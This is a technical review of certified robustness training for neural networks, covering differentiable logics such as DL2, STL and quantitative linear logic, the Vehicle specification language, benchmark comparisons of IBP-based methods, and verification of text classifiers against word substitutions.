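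Making any one part of an "and" truer should make the whole truer. Varnai and Dimarogonas, who proposed a differentiable logic called STL in 2020, named this property shadow-lifting, and Gödel's "and" lacks it. They proved that no "and" on the real numbers can have this property while also being associative (the grouping of three parts doesn't matter) and idempotent ("A and A" is worth the same as A). Gödel logic lacks shadow-lifting, STL lacks associativity, and DL2 lacks idempotence, so writing the same requirement twice in DL2 doubles its loss.

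Such rules are easy to get slightly wrong. Affeldt and colleagues formalised all seven logics in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and found errors in earlier pen-and-paper work, including some of their own. For instance, a fuzzy logic has to rescale comparisons between arbitrary numbers to fit between 0 and 1, and nobody had proved the rescaling correct because it seemed obvious.

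### What happens to "for all"

A robustness requirement begins with "for all x′ in the ball", and none of the rules above translates those words. Training on the whole requirement would mean minimising the largest value of the logical loss in the ball. In practice, developers evaluate the loss at random points or at a point found by an attack, usually PGD. A loss of zero then shows that the formula holds at the points tried, but doesn't prove that it holds throughout the ball. Ślusarz and colleagues point out that DL2 handles "for all" outside its own language, so the formula it translates concerns only a single point.

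The choice of logic also affects how well the attack finds violations. Suppose an output must stay at or below 1, and it is 0.98 at the starting point. DL2's loss is max(0.98 − 1, 0) = 0 there and zero at all nearby points. PGD therefore has no gradient to follow and stays where it is, even if a violation is a few steps away. STL uses the plain difference, −0.02, which an attack can still try to raise. Flinkow and colleagues suspect this is one reason DL2 and the fuzzy logics perform poorly in their experiments.

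### One specification for training and verification

Training and verification tools take requirements in different formats. If a developer writes the requirement separately for each tool, nothing guarantees that the versions agree. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) presents a language in which the developer writes the requirement once. A compiler then produces a training loss, queries for the verifier Marabou, and code for Agda, a proof assistant in which the developer can reason about the rest of the system.

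Their example is a car on a straight road 6 units wide, in a crosswind. A small neural network reads the current and previous position sensor values, x and y, and outputs a change in velocity. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. An Agda proof, which works through the time steps by induction, reduces this to a requirement on the network alone:

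$$|x| \le 3.25 \;\wedge\; |y| \le 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x, y) + 2x - y| < 1.25$$

The network receives positions rescaled from metres to numbers between 0 and 1, so the limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. It is difficult to connect proofs about the real-world quantities with proofs about the rescaled ones, a problem Daggitt and colleagues call the embedding gap. Vehicle does the conversion automatically and produces two queries for Marabou. In one, Marabou searches for an allowed input that makes the expression too large, and in the other, for one that makes it too small. If neither input exists, the requirement holds for every pair of sensor readings in the range.

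For training, Vehicle splits the implication in two. It samples from the region defined by the limits on x and y, and turns only the condition on the network's output into a loss, using DL2 or one of four fuzzy logics. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the loss and the Marabou queries express the same requirement. They also say that training "does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the specification after training", and that how to ensure this is an open problem.

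The guarantee comes from Marabou's result, which Vehicle ties to one particular network by storing it with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network file. If anyone retrains the network, the hash changes and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has run again. The proof still depends on trusting Vehicle, because Agda accepts the result from Vehicle without checking a proof of it. Vehicle also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, although real hardware rounds. It can verify only what Marabou supports, which excludes nonlinear constraints and requirements that mix "for all" with "there exists".

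### Four meanings of robustness

Writing a requirement down forces a choice that informal talk of robustness conceals. Casadio and colleagues distinguish four properties, each of which must hold for every x′ within ε of x:

| Property | Condition at every x′ in the ball |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct class has the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | The correct class's output is above a threshold η |
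| Standard robustness | The output differs from the output at x by at most δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | The output differs from the output at x by at most L times the distance from x to x′ |

Classification robustness is the local robustness that most certified training aims for. The strong version comes from Fischer and colleagues' work on DL2. Casadio and colleagues, who named it, explain that classification robustness itself cannot become a DL2 loss because "has the highest score" involves picking a maximum, which is not differentiable. Flinkow and colleagues later avoided this problem by writing the requirement as a series of comparisons, one for each rival class.

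Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because no point in the ball is further than ε from x. The converse is false, because an output that jumps by 0.5 within a tiny distance of x can satisfy standard robustness with δ = 1 but violates the Lipschitz condition for any moderate L.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the outputs are probabilities and η is at least 0.5, since no other class can then match the correct one. The implication fails with η = 0.4, because the correct class could have a probability of 45% and another class 48%. It also fails if the outputs are raw scores, which need not sum to one.

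The two classification properties neither imply standard or Lipschitz robustness nor follow from them. Suppose a network gives an image a 51% probability of being a 7. A perturbation that lowers this to 49% may change the class, although the output has barely moved. One that raises it from 51% to 91% leaves the class unchanged but moves the output a long way. Casadio and colleagues consider standard robustness the better measure in both cases, since an ambiguous image may really lie on the border between two classes. But neither standard nor Lipschitz robustness depends on the correct class, so a network that gives every image the same output satisfies both perfectly.

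### Training for one property and verifying another

Casadio and colleagues trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and on German traffic signs cut down to ten classes. For each dataset they trained one network on the prediction loss alone and three others with a DL2 loss for one of the properties, using PGD to search the ball. They set ε = 0.1, δ = 10, η = 0.52 and L = 10. Marabou then tried to verify three of the properties on 200 test images, using networks with a single hidden layer of 30 neurons. These are the percentages of images on which it succeeded:

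| Dataset | Trained for | Classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Prediction only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| | Strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| | Standard | 2.0 | 65.8 | 0.0 |
| | Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs | Prediction only | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Strong classification | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Standard | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| | Lipschitz | 4.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 |

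Lipschitz training gave the best results on both datasets. Marabou still could not prove the Lipschitz property for any image, even though the networks were trained directly on it. Some of these failures may not be real violations, because Casadio and colleagues describe Lipschitz robustness as not yet feasible for verifiers such as Marabou.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that developers who want to verify the weaker property should train for the stronger one. Their results fit this advice, but the settings also favoured Lipschitz training. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz condition allows the output to change by at most 1, whereas the standard condition allows 10. Training for standard robustness with δ = 1 might therefore have done nearly as well.

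The large δ also helps explain how a network can reach 100% on standard robustness but only 34% on classification robustness. If every score may move by 10, a class can lose a lead of up to 20 over its rival without violating the condition.

Strong classification training hardly helped. On Fashion-MNIST, the rise from 1.5% to 2.0% is one extra image out of 200. The theoretical reason to expect a larger gain assumes a softmax at the end of the network. Marabou could not handle a softmax, so the verified networks output raw scores limited to between −100 and 100.

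Casadio and colleagues also attacked versions of the networks with 100 hidden neurons. Ordinary adversarial training defended best against attacks on standard and strong classification robustness, followed by the Lipschitz loss. But the logical losses preserved clean accuracy much better. On traffic signs, the Lipschitz network reached 93.1%, almost ten points more than the adversarially trained one.

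Data augmentation made the small networks easier to attack but helped an 18-layer one. Augmenting with FGSM copies raised the small networks' clean accuracy on traffic signs to 94.5%. Marabou did not verify any of the augmented networks, so the evidence on their robustness comes only from attacks.

### When is a logical loss adequate?

In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for an adequate logical loss. A low loss should guarantee that the requirement holds, and a network that meets the requirement should have a low loss.

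Affeldt and colleagues judge each logic by whether full truth in it matches ordinary yes-or-no truth. DL2 passes because its loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. Łukasiewicz logic, another fuzzy logic, fails because its "or" can add the truth values of the two parts, so two half-true statements can make a fully true one.

Capucci and colleagues object that DL2's result has little practical use, because training almost never brings the loss to exactly zero. The result doesn't establish what a loss of 0.2 means or why reducing the loss from 0.9 to 0.2 should help. They also find it unreasonable that one network passes and another fails when the two are almost identical and fall just either side of a limit. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis within one research circle, since Ekaterina Komendantskaya co-wrote both papers.

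Their alternative is quantitative linear logic, or QLL. It treats "r is at most s" as the plain difference r − s, so negative values mean that the requirement holds with room to spare. For two parts with values a and b, it uses

$$a \text{ and } b = \tfrac{1}{p}\ln\!\big(e^{pa} + e^{pb}\big), \qquad a \text{ or } b = -\tfrac{1}{p}\ln\!\big(e^{-pa} + e^{-pb}\big)$$

The number p is called the hardness. As p grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two values and "or" approaches the smaller. In the dog example, the two violations were 0.3 and 0.6. With p = 5, QLL gives a loss of 0.64, with slopes of −0.18 for "mammal" and −0.82 for "animal". Training therefore raises both scores, but it raises "animal" more because its violation is larger.

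Capucci and colleagues then build a system of logical deduction in which every proof has a numerical strength. They prove that the strongest proof of a formula has strength e^(−loss). A loss of 0.64 corresponds to a strength of 0.53, and lowering the loss always raises the strength. Unlike DL2's result, this gives every value of the loss a logical meaning.

"Proof" here means a graded deduction about the network's outputs at one given input, not a verifier's certificate. Even at that input, a low loss doesn't settle whether the requirement holds. Flinkow and colleagues prove that a formula is true exactly when its QLL value is at most zero, but only for infinite hardness, and training uses a finite hardness p. Suppose a requirement offers two alternatives and the network misses each by 0.1. With p = 5, the "or" rule gives 0.1 − (ln 2)/5, or about −0.04, which is negative although both alternatives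 are false.

### Testing quantitative linear logic

Flinkow and colleagues compared QLL with DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics on small convolutional networks. They trained each network from five random starts and gave Marabou 30 seconds per query. They also attacked each network twice, once with a loss from the logic used in training and once with a QLL loss. The following averages are for classification robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.2, a selection from the eight training methods they tested:

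| Trained with | Clean accuracy | Survived own-logic attack | Survived QLL attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 97.6% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Product | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% |

The fuzzy logics look best when a developer attacks each network with the loss used to train it. The attack fails on almost every image because that loss gives it little guidance. Changing only the attack's loss reduced the Gödel network's score from 94.7% to 0.3%. A developer who relied on the original attack would have reported one of the least robust networks as the most robust.

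QLL has the highest verified figure, but its standard deviation across the five runs was 23.2 percentage points, and Marabou reached no answer on a further 30% of images. At half the radius, Marabou verified 88.2% for QLL and 38.6% for DL2.

There is also a simpler explanation for QLL's lead on this property. The formula requires the correct class's score to be at least as high as every class's score, including its own. If mᵢ is the margin over wrong class i, QLL translates it as

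$$\tfrac{1}{p}\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-p\,m_i}\Big)$$

With p = 1, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With p = 5, the value used here, it is cross-entropy with the scores multiplied by five and the result divided by five. QLL training for classification robustness is therefore close to standard PGD training. The experiments did not include a network trained with PGD on plain cross-entropy, so they cannot separate the benefit of the logic from that of a familiar loss.

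A less standard requirement, for Fashion-MNIST, is that the correct class of a clothing item must score at least as high as every type of footwear, and the correct class of a footwear item at least as high as every type of clothing. Training with QLL at p = 1 achieved 97.4% verified satisfaction, compared with 31.0% for DL2 and at most 28.4% for STL. Clean accuracy with QLL was 84.4%, down from 87.4% without a logical loss.

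Flinkow and colleagues say that QLL consistently outperformed the other logics, which overstates some of the results. On strong classification robustness, QLL and STL had identical scores because the simplified formula contains no "and" or "or" and both logics translate the comparison in the same way. Both reached 93.4% on MNIST, far above DL2's 24.2%, even though no DL2 network failed under its own attack. This comparison supports the idea that a loss should keep changing after the requirement is met. On the dice photographs, the best verified result for "never report both of two opposite faces" was 82.9% for QLL and 82.4% for STL, on a test set of only 68 images. For "report exactly one of each opposite pair", QLL scored 14.7% and STL 10.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

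Capucci and colleagues call these experiments independent, but Capucci and Komendantskaya co-wrote both papers. Flinkow and colleagues are more cautious about what the theory explains. They acknowledge that they have no bound linking the loss value to satisfaction of the original requirement, and that their small models and datasets do not represent real applications.

The theory also does not cover the quantifier "for all". Capucci and colleagues leave the search of the ball to PGD, and their theorem applies separately to each point PGD finds. They hope to add quantifiers that average over a region instead of searching it for the worst point. Such an average would be smoother to train on, but violations in a small part of the region would hardly change it.

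## How well do these methods work on image benchmarks?

Most studies of certified training use the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7, and the same few tests, chiefly CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 8/255 and TinyImageNet at 1/255. Their results are still hard to compare, because every method lets the developer trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. The reported accuracies therefore depend on the balance the researchers chose as well as on the method.

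### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Kaulen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing methods over the whole range of trade-offs. They gave IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP 300 training runs each per benchmark. An optimiser chose new settings based on earlier results, varying the learning rate, the lengths of warm-up and ramp-up, the training radius and each method's own weights together. They scored every network with fast incomplete verifiers. For each method, they kept the networks that no other run matched or beat on both accuracies. These networks form a trade-off curve called a Pareto front. They then ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on a selection from each curve, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

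CTBench, a benchmark that Mao, Balauca and Vechev published in 2025, was an earlier attempt at a fair comparison. They put the methods into one software library and tuned each by grid search, with up to 250 runs, but they aimed only for high certified accuracy. The table sets their results beside comparable points from the new curves:

| Benchmark | Method | CTBench clean | CTBench certified | Retuned clean | Retuned certified |
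|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.59% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
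| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% | 32.12% | 21.60% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% | 22.14% | 30.82% | 22.20% |
| | SABR | 30.58% | 20.96% | 42.10% | 27.42% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

Tuning explains much of the apparent difference between methods. In CTBench, SABR trails MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet by almost seven points of certified accuracy. With better settings, SABR nearly matches MTL-IBP's CTBench figure and has the highest clean accuracy of the four methods. Better settings also raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by almost nine points. Kaulen and colleagues found that the two older methods need a gradual shift from clean to verified loss, controlled by the weight κ, to get good results, but later researchers had dropped it.

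Small differences in the table mean little. When the researchers retrained their chosen configurations from three random starts, the standard deviation reached about half a point, so they treat smaller gaps as ties. The search trained each configuration only once, so a configuration could appear on the curve because of a lucky run. Both studies also tuned their settings on the test images, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

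At the two smaller radii, SABR tends to give higher clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP tends to give higher certified accuracy. No points on the combined curve at these radii come from IBP or CROWN-IBP.

### Stalled progress at larger radii

At ε = 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined curve. After retuning, their certified accuracies are within about one percentage point of each other, and plain IBP has the highest. CTBench had suggested that the methods converge to the same certified accuracy at this radius. Kaulen and colleagues confirm this and also find smaller differences in clean accuracy than CTBench implied.

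Certified accuracy at 8/255 has also improved little over time. In 2021, Shi and colleagues reached 34.97% with an improved form of IBP training. In 2026, AD-CERT, the distillation method from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, reached 35.84%. Its lead over the MTL-IBP result in CTBench is 0.43 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Between 2021 and 2026, certified accuracy rose much more at 2/255, from 52.85% to about 65%, and on TinyImageNet, from 17.87% to 30.67%.

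The network architecture may be part of the problem. SortNet, whose layers cannot increase the largest coordinate difference between two inputs, reached 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, with 54.84% clean accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius, though this is still a conjecture. SortNet is not a general solution either, since its certified accuracy is only 56.94% at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet.

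Results have levelled off on MNIST as well. At ε = 0.3, well-tuned IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all certify between 93% and 94% of images, which leaves little room for improvement. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by contrast, almost two thirds of the test images still have no certificate.

### How much depends on the verifier

Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier. The original MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had 80.11% clean accuracy. For this same network, a fast incomplete verifier certified 51.35% of the test images, and branch-and-bound certified 63.24%. On roughly 1,200 of the 10,000 images, the network was robust but the fast verifier could not prove it.

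The difference between incomplete and complete verifiers appears even larger for SABR, although the figures come from two networks. Kaulen and colleagues trained a new network with SABR's published settings, and the incomplete verifier CROWN certified 46.29% of images. The original SABR paper reported 62.84% with a complete verifier. The new network was 64.06% accurate under attack, so no verifier could have certified more than that.

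The choice of verifier matters much less at 8/255, where branch-and-bound raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy only from 34.64% to 35.44%. Training at that radius relies much more on the IBP bound, so a stronger verifier can certify few additional images. A stronger verifier also adds little for networks trained on IBP alone, even at 2/255. For one such network, CROWN certified 53.21% of images and an attack failed on 57.50%, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most about 4.3 percentage points.

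This also affects how far to trust the new trade-off curves, because the search used fast verifiers to pick promising settings. Among the MTL-IBP networks on the curves, the fast and complete verifiers gave almost the same ranking at 8/255, with a correlation of 0.98, but at 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33. Each figure comes from about a dozen networks that were already close in quality, so neither is precise. Still, the search may well have missed better MTL-IBP settings at 2/255 because the fast verifier underrated them.

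### The gap between empirical and certified accuracy

The best empirical results are far higher than any of these certified ones. The vision transformer of Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about twice the best certified accuracy of a ReLU network. It is tempting to read the whole difference as the cost of certification, but the networks differ in almost every respect. The adversarially trained teacher of a CC-Dist student helps to separate the causes:

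| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | Adversarial, with synthetic images | 95.13% | 72.03% | Not reported |
| CNN-7 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% of 500 images |
| CNN-7 | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% |

The first drop, of 30 points in AutoAttack accuracy, comes from using a smaller network, no synthetic images and a much shorter training schedule, not from certified training. Training the same architecture for certification lowers AutoAttack accuracy by another 4.8 points. The remaining 1.3 points come from test images on which AutoAttack found no adversarial example but the verifier could not prove robustness.

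Certification still has a meaningful drawback, since certified training continues to use CNN-7 partly because larger networks are hard to bound and verify. Clean accuracy also follows a different pattern, dropping 17 points in the first step and 23 in the second. Extra data might recover some of this loss, since the CC-Dist paper cites evidence that generated images improve certified networks with built-in Lipschitz limits.

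At smaller radii, more images withstand the attack but the verifier cannot certify them. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist networks averaged 70.62% AutoAttack accuracy and 64.43% certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet the figures were 32.30% and 27.61%. The largest test in that study used ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes. At 1/255, clean accuracy averaged 28.62%, AutoAttack accuracy 18.35% and certified accuracy 14.12%. An adversarially trained teacher had 40.30% clean accuracy and 25.34% AutoAttack accuracy, but the verifier could not certify it on any of the first 500 test images. Those 500 images are a poor sample, since one student had only 5.6% certified accuracy on them, compared with the 14.12% average over the full set.

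### Using verifier bounds to resist attacks

Researchers commonly assume that certified training makes networks easier to verify but less empirically robust. In 2024, De Palma and colleagues tested whether its loss terms could improve robustness to attacks if tuned for that purpose. They added MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP or ForwAbs to one-step adversarial training, which takes little compute but is prone to catastrophic overfitting.

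They first trained PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with FGSM, the attack most likely to cause the collapse. Without the added terms, accuracy against seven-step PGD fell to almost zero about halfway through training at ε = 8/255, and by the third epoch at 24/255. Each of the three terms prevented this at both radii. The researchers showed the successful runs with the smallest term weights they had tried, and used the test set to pick those runs. The experiment therefore shows that the terms can prevent the collapse, but it doesn't measure how reliably they do so.

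A more realistic experiment used N-FGSM, which resists the collapse better than FGSM. The researchers chose the weights on held-out images to maximise AutoAttack accuracy at 24/255, then reused them at smaller radii. N-FGSM alone lost much of its robustness at 20/255 and 24/255, and all three terms prevented this. At 12/255, the terms substantially reduced AutoAttack accuracy because weights suited to the largest radius were too strong there.

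The study also compared these methods with multi-step adversarial training on networks of different depths. These are the average AutoAttack accuracies over five runs on CIFAR-10 at 24/255:

| Network | Exp-IBP | ForwAbs | Five-step PGD | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 13.67% | 12.92% | 12.39% | 15.83% |
| CNN-7 | 14.50% | 14.98% | 13.29% | 16.03% |
| CNN-5 | 15.26% | 14.36% | 12.94% | 15.28% |

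On the 18-layer network, Exp-IBP's lead over five-step PGD is about the size of the variation between runs. Five-step PGD is also a fairly weak baseline. Each step moved a pixel by ε/4, so five steps can move it at most 1.25ε, which is not enough to cross a ball 2ε wide. Ten steps are enough, and ten-step PGD scored two points higher than Exp-IBP on that network. On the five-layer network, the two methods were level.

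Depth matters because deeper networks start with a much larger IBP loss. Before training, the average loss at 24/255 was about 10,000 for CNN-5, 900,000 for CNN-7 and 2 × 10¹⁶ for PreActResNet18. Reducing such a large loss distorts the network more and requires unusual settings. The best ForwAbs weight for PreActResNet18, for example, was around 10⁻²⁴.

The strongest results came from CNN-7 with a longer schedule of 160 epochs:

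| Training | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 24/255 | Clean, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 57.46% |
| Five-step PGD | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 49.31% |
| Ten-step PGD | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 39.99% |
| ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 30.15% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 23.03% |
| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 23.51% |

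IBP training uses no attack, yet at 24/255 it beat ten-step PGD by 1.6 points, a margin larger than the uncertainty in either average. At 16/255 the difference is too small to be sure of, and at 8/255 IBP was almost 11 points behind.

Training with IBP also leaves much less doubt about true robust accuracy. At 24/255, IBP bounds alone certified 16.56% of the test images for the IBP-trained networks, so their average true robust accuracy lies between 16.56% and 16.73%. The same bounds certified none of the images for the networks trained with ten-step PGD, so the true robust accuracy of those networks could be close to 15.14% or well below it.

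All these figures are low in absolute terms. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has 10% clean, robust and certified accuracy. IBP is 6.7 points above this baseline, and ten-step PGD is 5.1 points above it. IBP's small advantage comes with a loss of more than 16 points of clean accuracy. Few developers would accept that trade, so the result is more interesting as evidence about training than as a practical method.

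The gains did not carry over to harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ten-step PGD reached 6.15% AutoAttack accuracy with the same long schedule at 24/255, compared with 4.31% for ForwAbs and 3.78% for IBP. The local-linearity regulariser ELLE also did much better there than the verification-derived terms. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, N-FGSM never collapsed on its own, but adding MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255.

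Early stopping is a simpler remedy for catastrophic overfitting. De Palma and colleagues tested it on held-out images with the 18-layer network and N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255, early stopping gave 12.80% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 15.88% for Exp-IBP at the end of training. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, it gave 4.34% and Exp-IBP gave 3.74%, but the results varied too much between runs to rank the two.

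### Does certified training usually weaken empirical robustness?

Earlier studies disagree on whether certified training gives better empirical robustness than multi-step adversarial training. De Bartolomeis and colleagues concluded in 2023 that it gave worse robustness, but Gowal and colleagues and CTBench both reported cases on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 where it did better.

Weak comparisons account for much of the disagreement. In CTBench, SABR kept 36.11% accuracy under attack and PGD training kept 35.93%, but the two figures come from different attacks and differ by only 0.18 points. De Palma and colleagues reached 37.76% on the same architecture with one-step N-FGSM training, and their ten-step PGD networks reached 40.14%. The common assumption that adversarial training gives higher accuracy under attack therefore holds at this radius when that training is well tuned.

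On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the AD-CERT student had 94.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly higher than its adversarially trained teacher's 93.83%.

A further comparison of published networks suggests that an IBP term improves robustness when the training attack fails on its own, but may reduce it when the attack works. Many of the leading mixed-loss networks use a crude one-step attack during training. When De Palma and colleagues trained CNN-7 on that attack alone, its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was zero, compared with 36.50% for the best published network with an added IBP term. At 2/255, training on the attack alone did not collapse and gave 74.46%, compared with 69.33% for the best published mixed-loss network. However, the mixed-loss networks had loss weights chosen for certified accuracy, so a smaller weight on the IBP term might have reduced robustness less at 2/255.

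### Training and verification time

Certified training can be about as fast as adversarial training. De Palma and colleagues found that an epoch of MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP with a one-step attack took slightly less time than an epoch of five-step PGD training. Ten-step PGD took almost twice as long as five-step PGD. ForwAbs took only a little longer than N-FGSM.

Tuning and complete verification take far more computation. The following figures from Kaulen and colleagues are for CNN-7, with each job running on one H100 graphics processor. The last column multiplies the average time per image by the 10,000 test images:

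| Benchmark | Method | Search for settings | Verification per image | Verification of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 96 hours | 7 seconds | 21 hours |
| | MTL-IBP | 237 hours | 47 seconds | 132 hours |
| | SABR | 227 hours | 52 seconds | 145 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 159 hours | 14 seconds | 38 hours |
| | MTL-IBP | 340 hours | 12 seconds | 33 hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 758 hours | 16 seconds | 45 hours |
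| | MTL-IBP | 1,577 hours | 37 seconds | 104 hours |

Verification takes longest at 2/255, where complete verifiers improve most on fast ones. At that setting, an MTL-IBP network certifies about nine percentage points more images than an IBP network but takes six times as long to verify. At 8/255, the two take about the same time and certify about the same share of images. Larger datasets also require more time. For CC-Dist on the reduced ImageNet, training took about four days and verification about twelve, even with a limit of 600 seconds per image.

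Verifiers spend most of their time on a few hard images. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208, and for the SABR networks from 1,585 hours to 227. Certified accuracy fell slightly, but mostly the same networks stayed on the trade-off curves. A short limit is therefore enough for comparing methods, though not for finding the highest accuracy a verifier can certify. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should now aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

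## Do these methods work for text and language models?

Every point in a perturbation ball around a photograph is itself an image, so a certificate for the ball covers inputs that could occur. Sentences are discrete, with nothing halfway between "good" and "great", so a network first converts each word or sentence into a vector, called its embedding, and verifiers work on regions of the vector space. Most vectors in that space do not correspond to any sentence, so a certificate for a region may cover points that no text could produce.

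### The embedding gap

Daggitt and colleagues used the term "embedding gap" for the difference between positions in metres and rescaled sensor readings. Rescaling is easy to undo, but nobody can list all the sentences whose embeddings lie in a given region. In a 2024 study of text, Casadio and colleagues describe two ways this can undermine a certificate.

A verified region may contain hardly any sentences. The proof is then correct but nearly useless, since it may cover only the sentence at the centre. A region may also contain sentences with a different meaning. In one example, a user mentions liking to chat to a human and asks "are you one?". The language model Vicuna rephrased this as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If one verified region contains both embeddings, the verifier has correctly proved that the classifier treats both sentences as asking whether the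 listener is human, but that requirement is wrong for the second sentence.

### Certificates against word substitutions

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) avoided part of the problem by building regions from real words. Each word has a list of allowed substitutes, and IBP starts from a box around the embeddings of the word and its substitutes. Suppose "good" has the embedding (0.4, 0.2), and its substitutes "great" and "fine" have (0.6, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3). The smallest box around them runs from 0.3 to 0.6 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. IBP carries one such box for each word through the network. If the resulting margins are positive, no combination of allowed substitutions can change the answer. With eight substitutes for every word, a 100-word review has 9^100 versions, or about 10^95, which is too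 many to test one by one.

The box also contains points that are not the embedding of any allowed word, such as (0.6, 0.3). IBP can fail because of such a point even though no attacker could use it. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) started from a tighter region, the convex hull, and also covered changes to single characters.

Both groups trained with IBP losses, on networks of roughly 100,000 parameters. Jia and colleagues certified classifiers that judge film reviews and networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Substitutes need care in the second task, because replacing "good" with "best" can change the correct answer. According to the survey by Casadio and colleagues, researchers later obtained deterministic certificates for transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, with about a million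 parameters. Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over randomly altered inputs, has worked on networks 100 to 1,000 times larger, but its guarantees hold only with high probability. Synonyms are still a common test case, and *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a framework for certifying the fairness of language models.

### Training on regions of similar meaning

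Casadio and colleagues extended the idea from single words to whole sentences. They used two datasets on which a chatbot's mistakes could matter. R-U-A-Robot contains 6,800 queries, half of which call for the chatbot to disclose that it is not human. The other contains 2,917 queries, about half of them medical questions that a chatbot should perhaps not answer. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Generate variants of each sentence by introducing typing errors, deleting or reordering words, or asking a language model for paraphrases.
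2. Convert the sentence and its variants into vectors, here of 30 numbers each.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all of them, after rotating the axes to make the boxes tighter.
4. During training, run PGD inside each box, with larger steps in the directions where the box is wider.
5. Run a verifier on every box.

The verifier checks only a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons, not the language model that produces the vectors.

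Casadio and colleagues measured both the share of regions that a verifier could prove and the share of newly generated variants that fell inside the regions. With ordinary training and the incomplete verifier ERAN, the results were:

| Dataset | Region around each sentence | Regions verified | New variants covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Ball, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| | Ball, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
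| | Box around word-level variants | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical | Ball, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| | Ball, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| | Box around paraphrases | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest balls are easy to verify, but on the medical data they contain only 10 of 11,209 new variants. Boxes around paraphrases contain about as many variants as the larger balls do, and ERAN verifies ten times as many boxes as larger balls, even though the boxes' average volume is 200 times larger. Whether a region can be verified therefore depends on its shape as well as its size.

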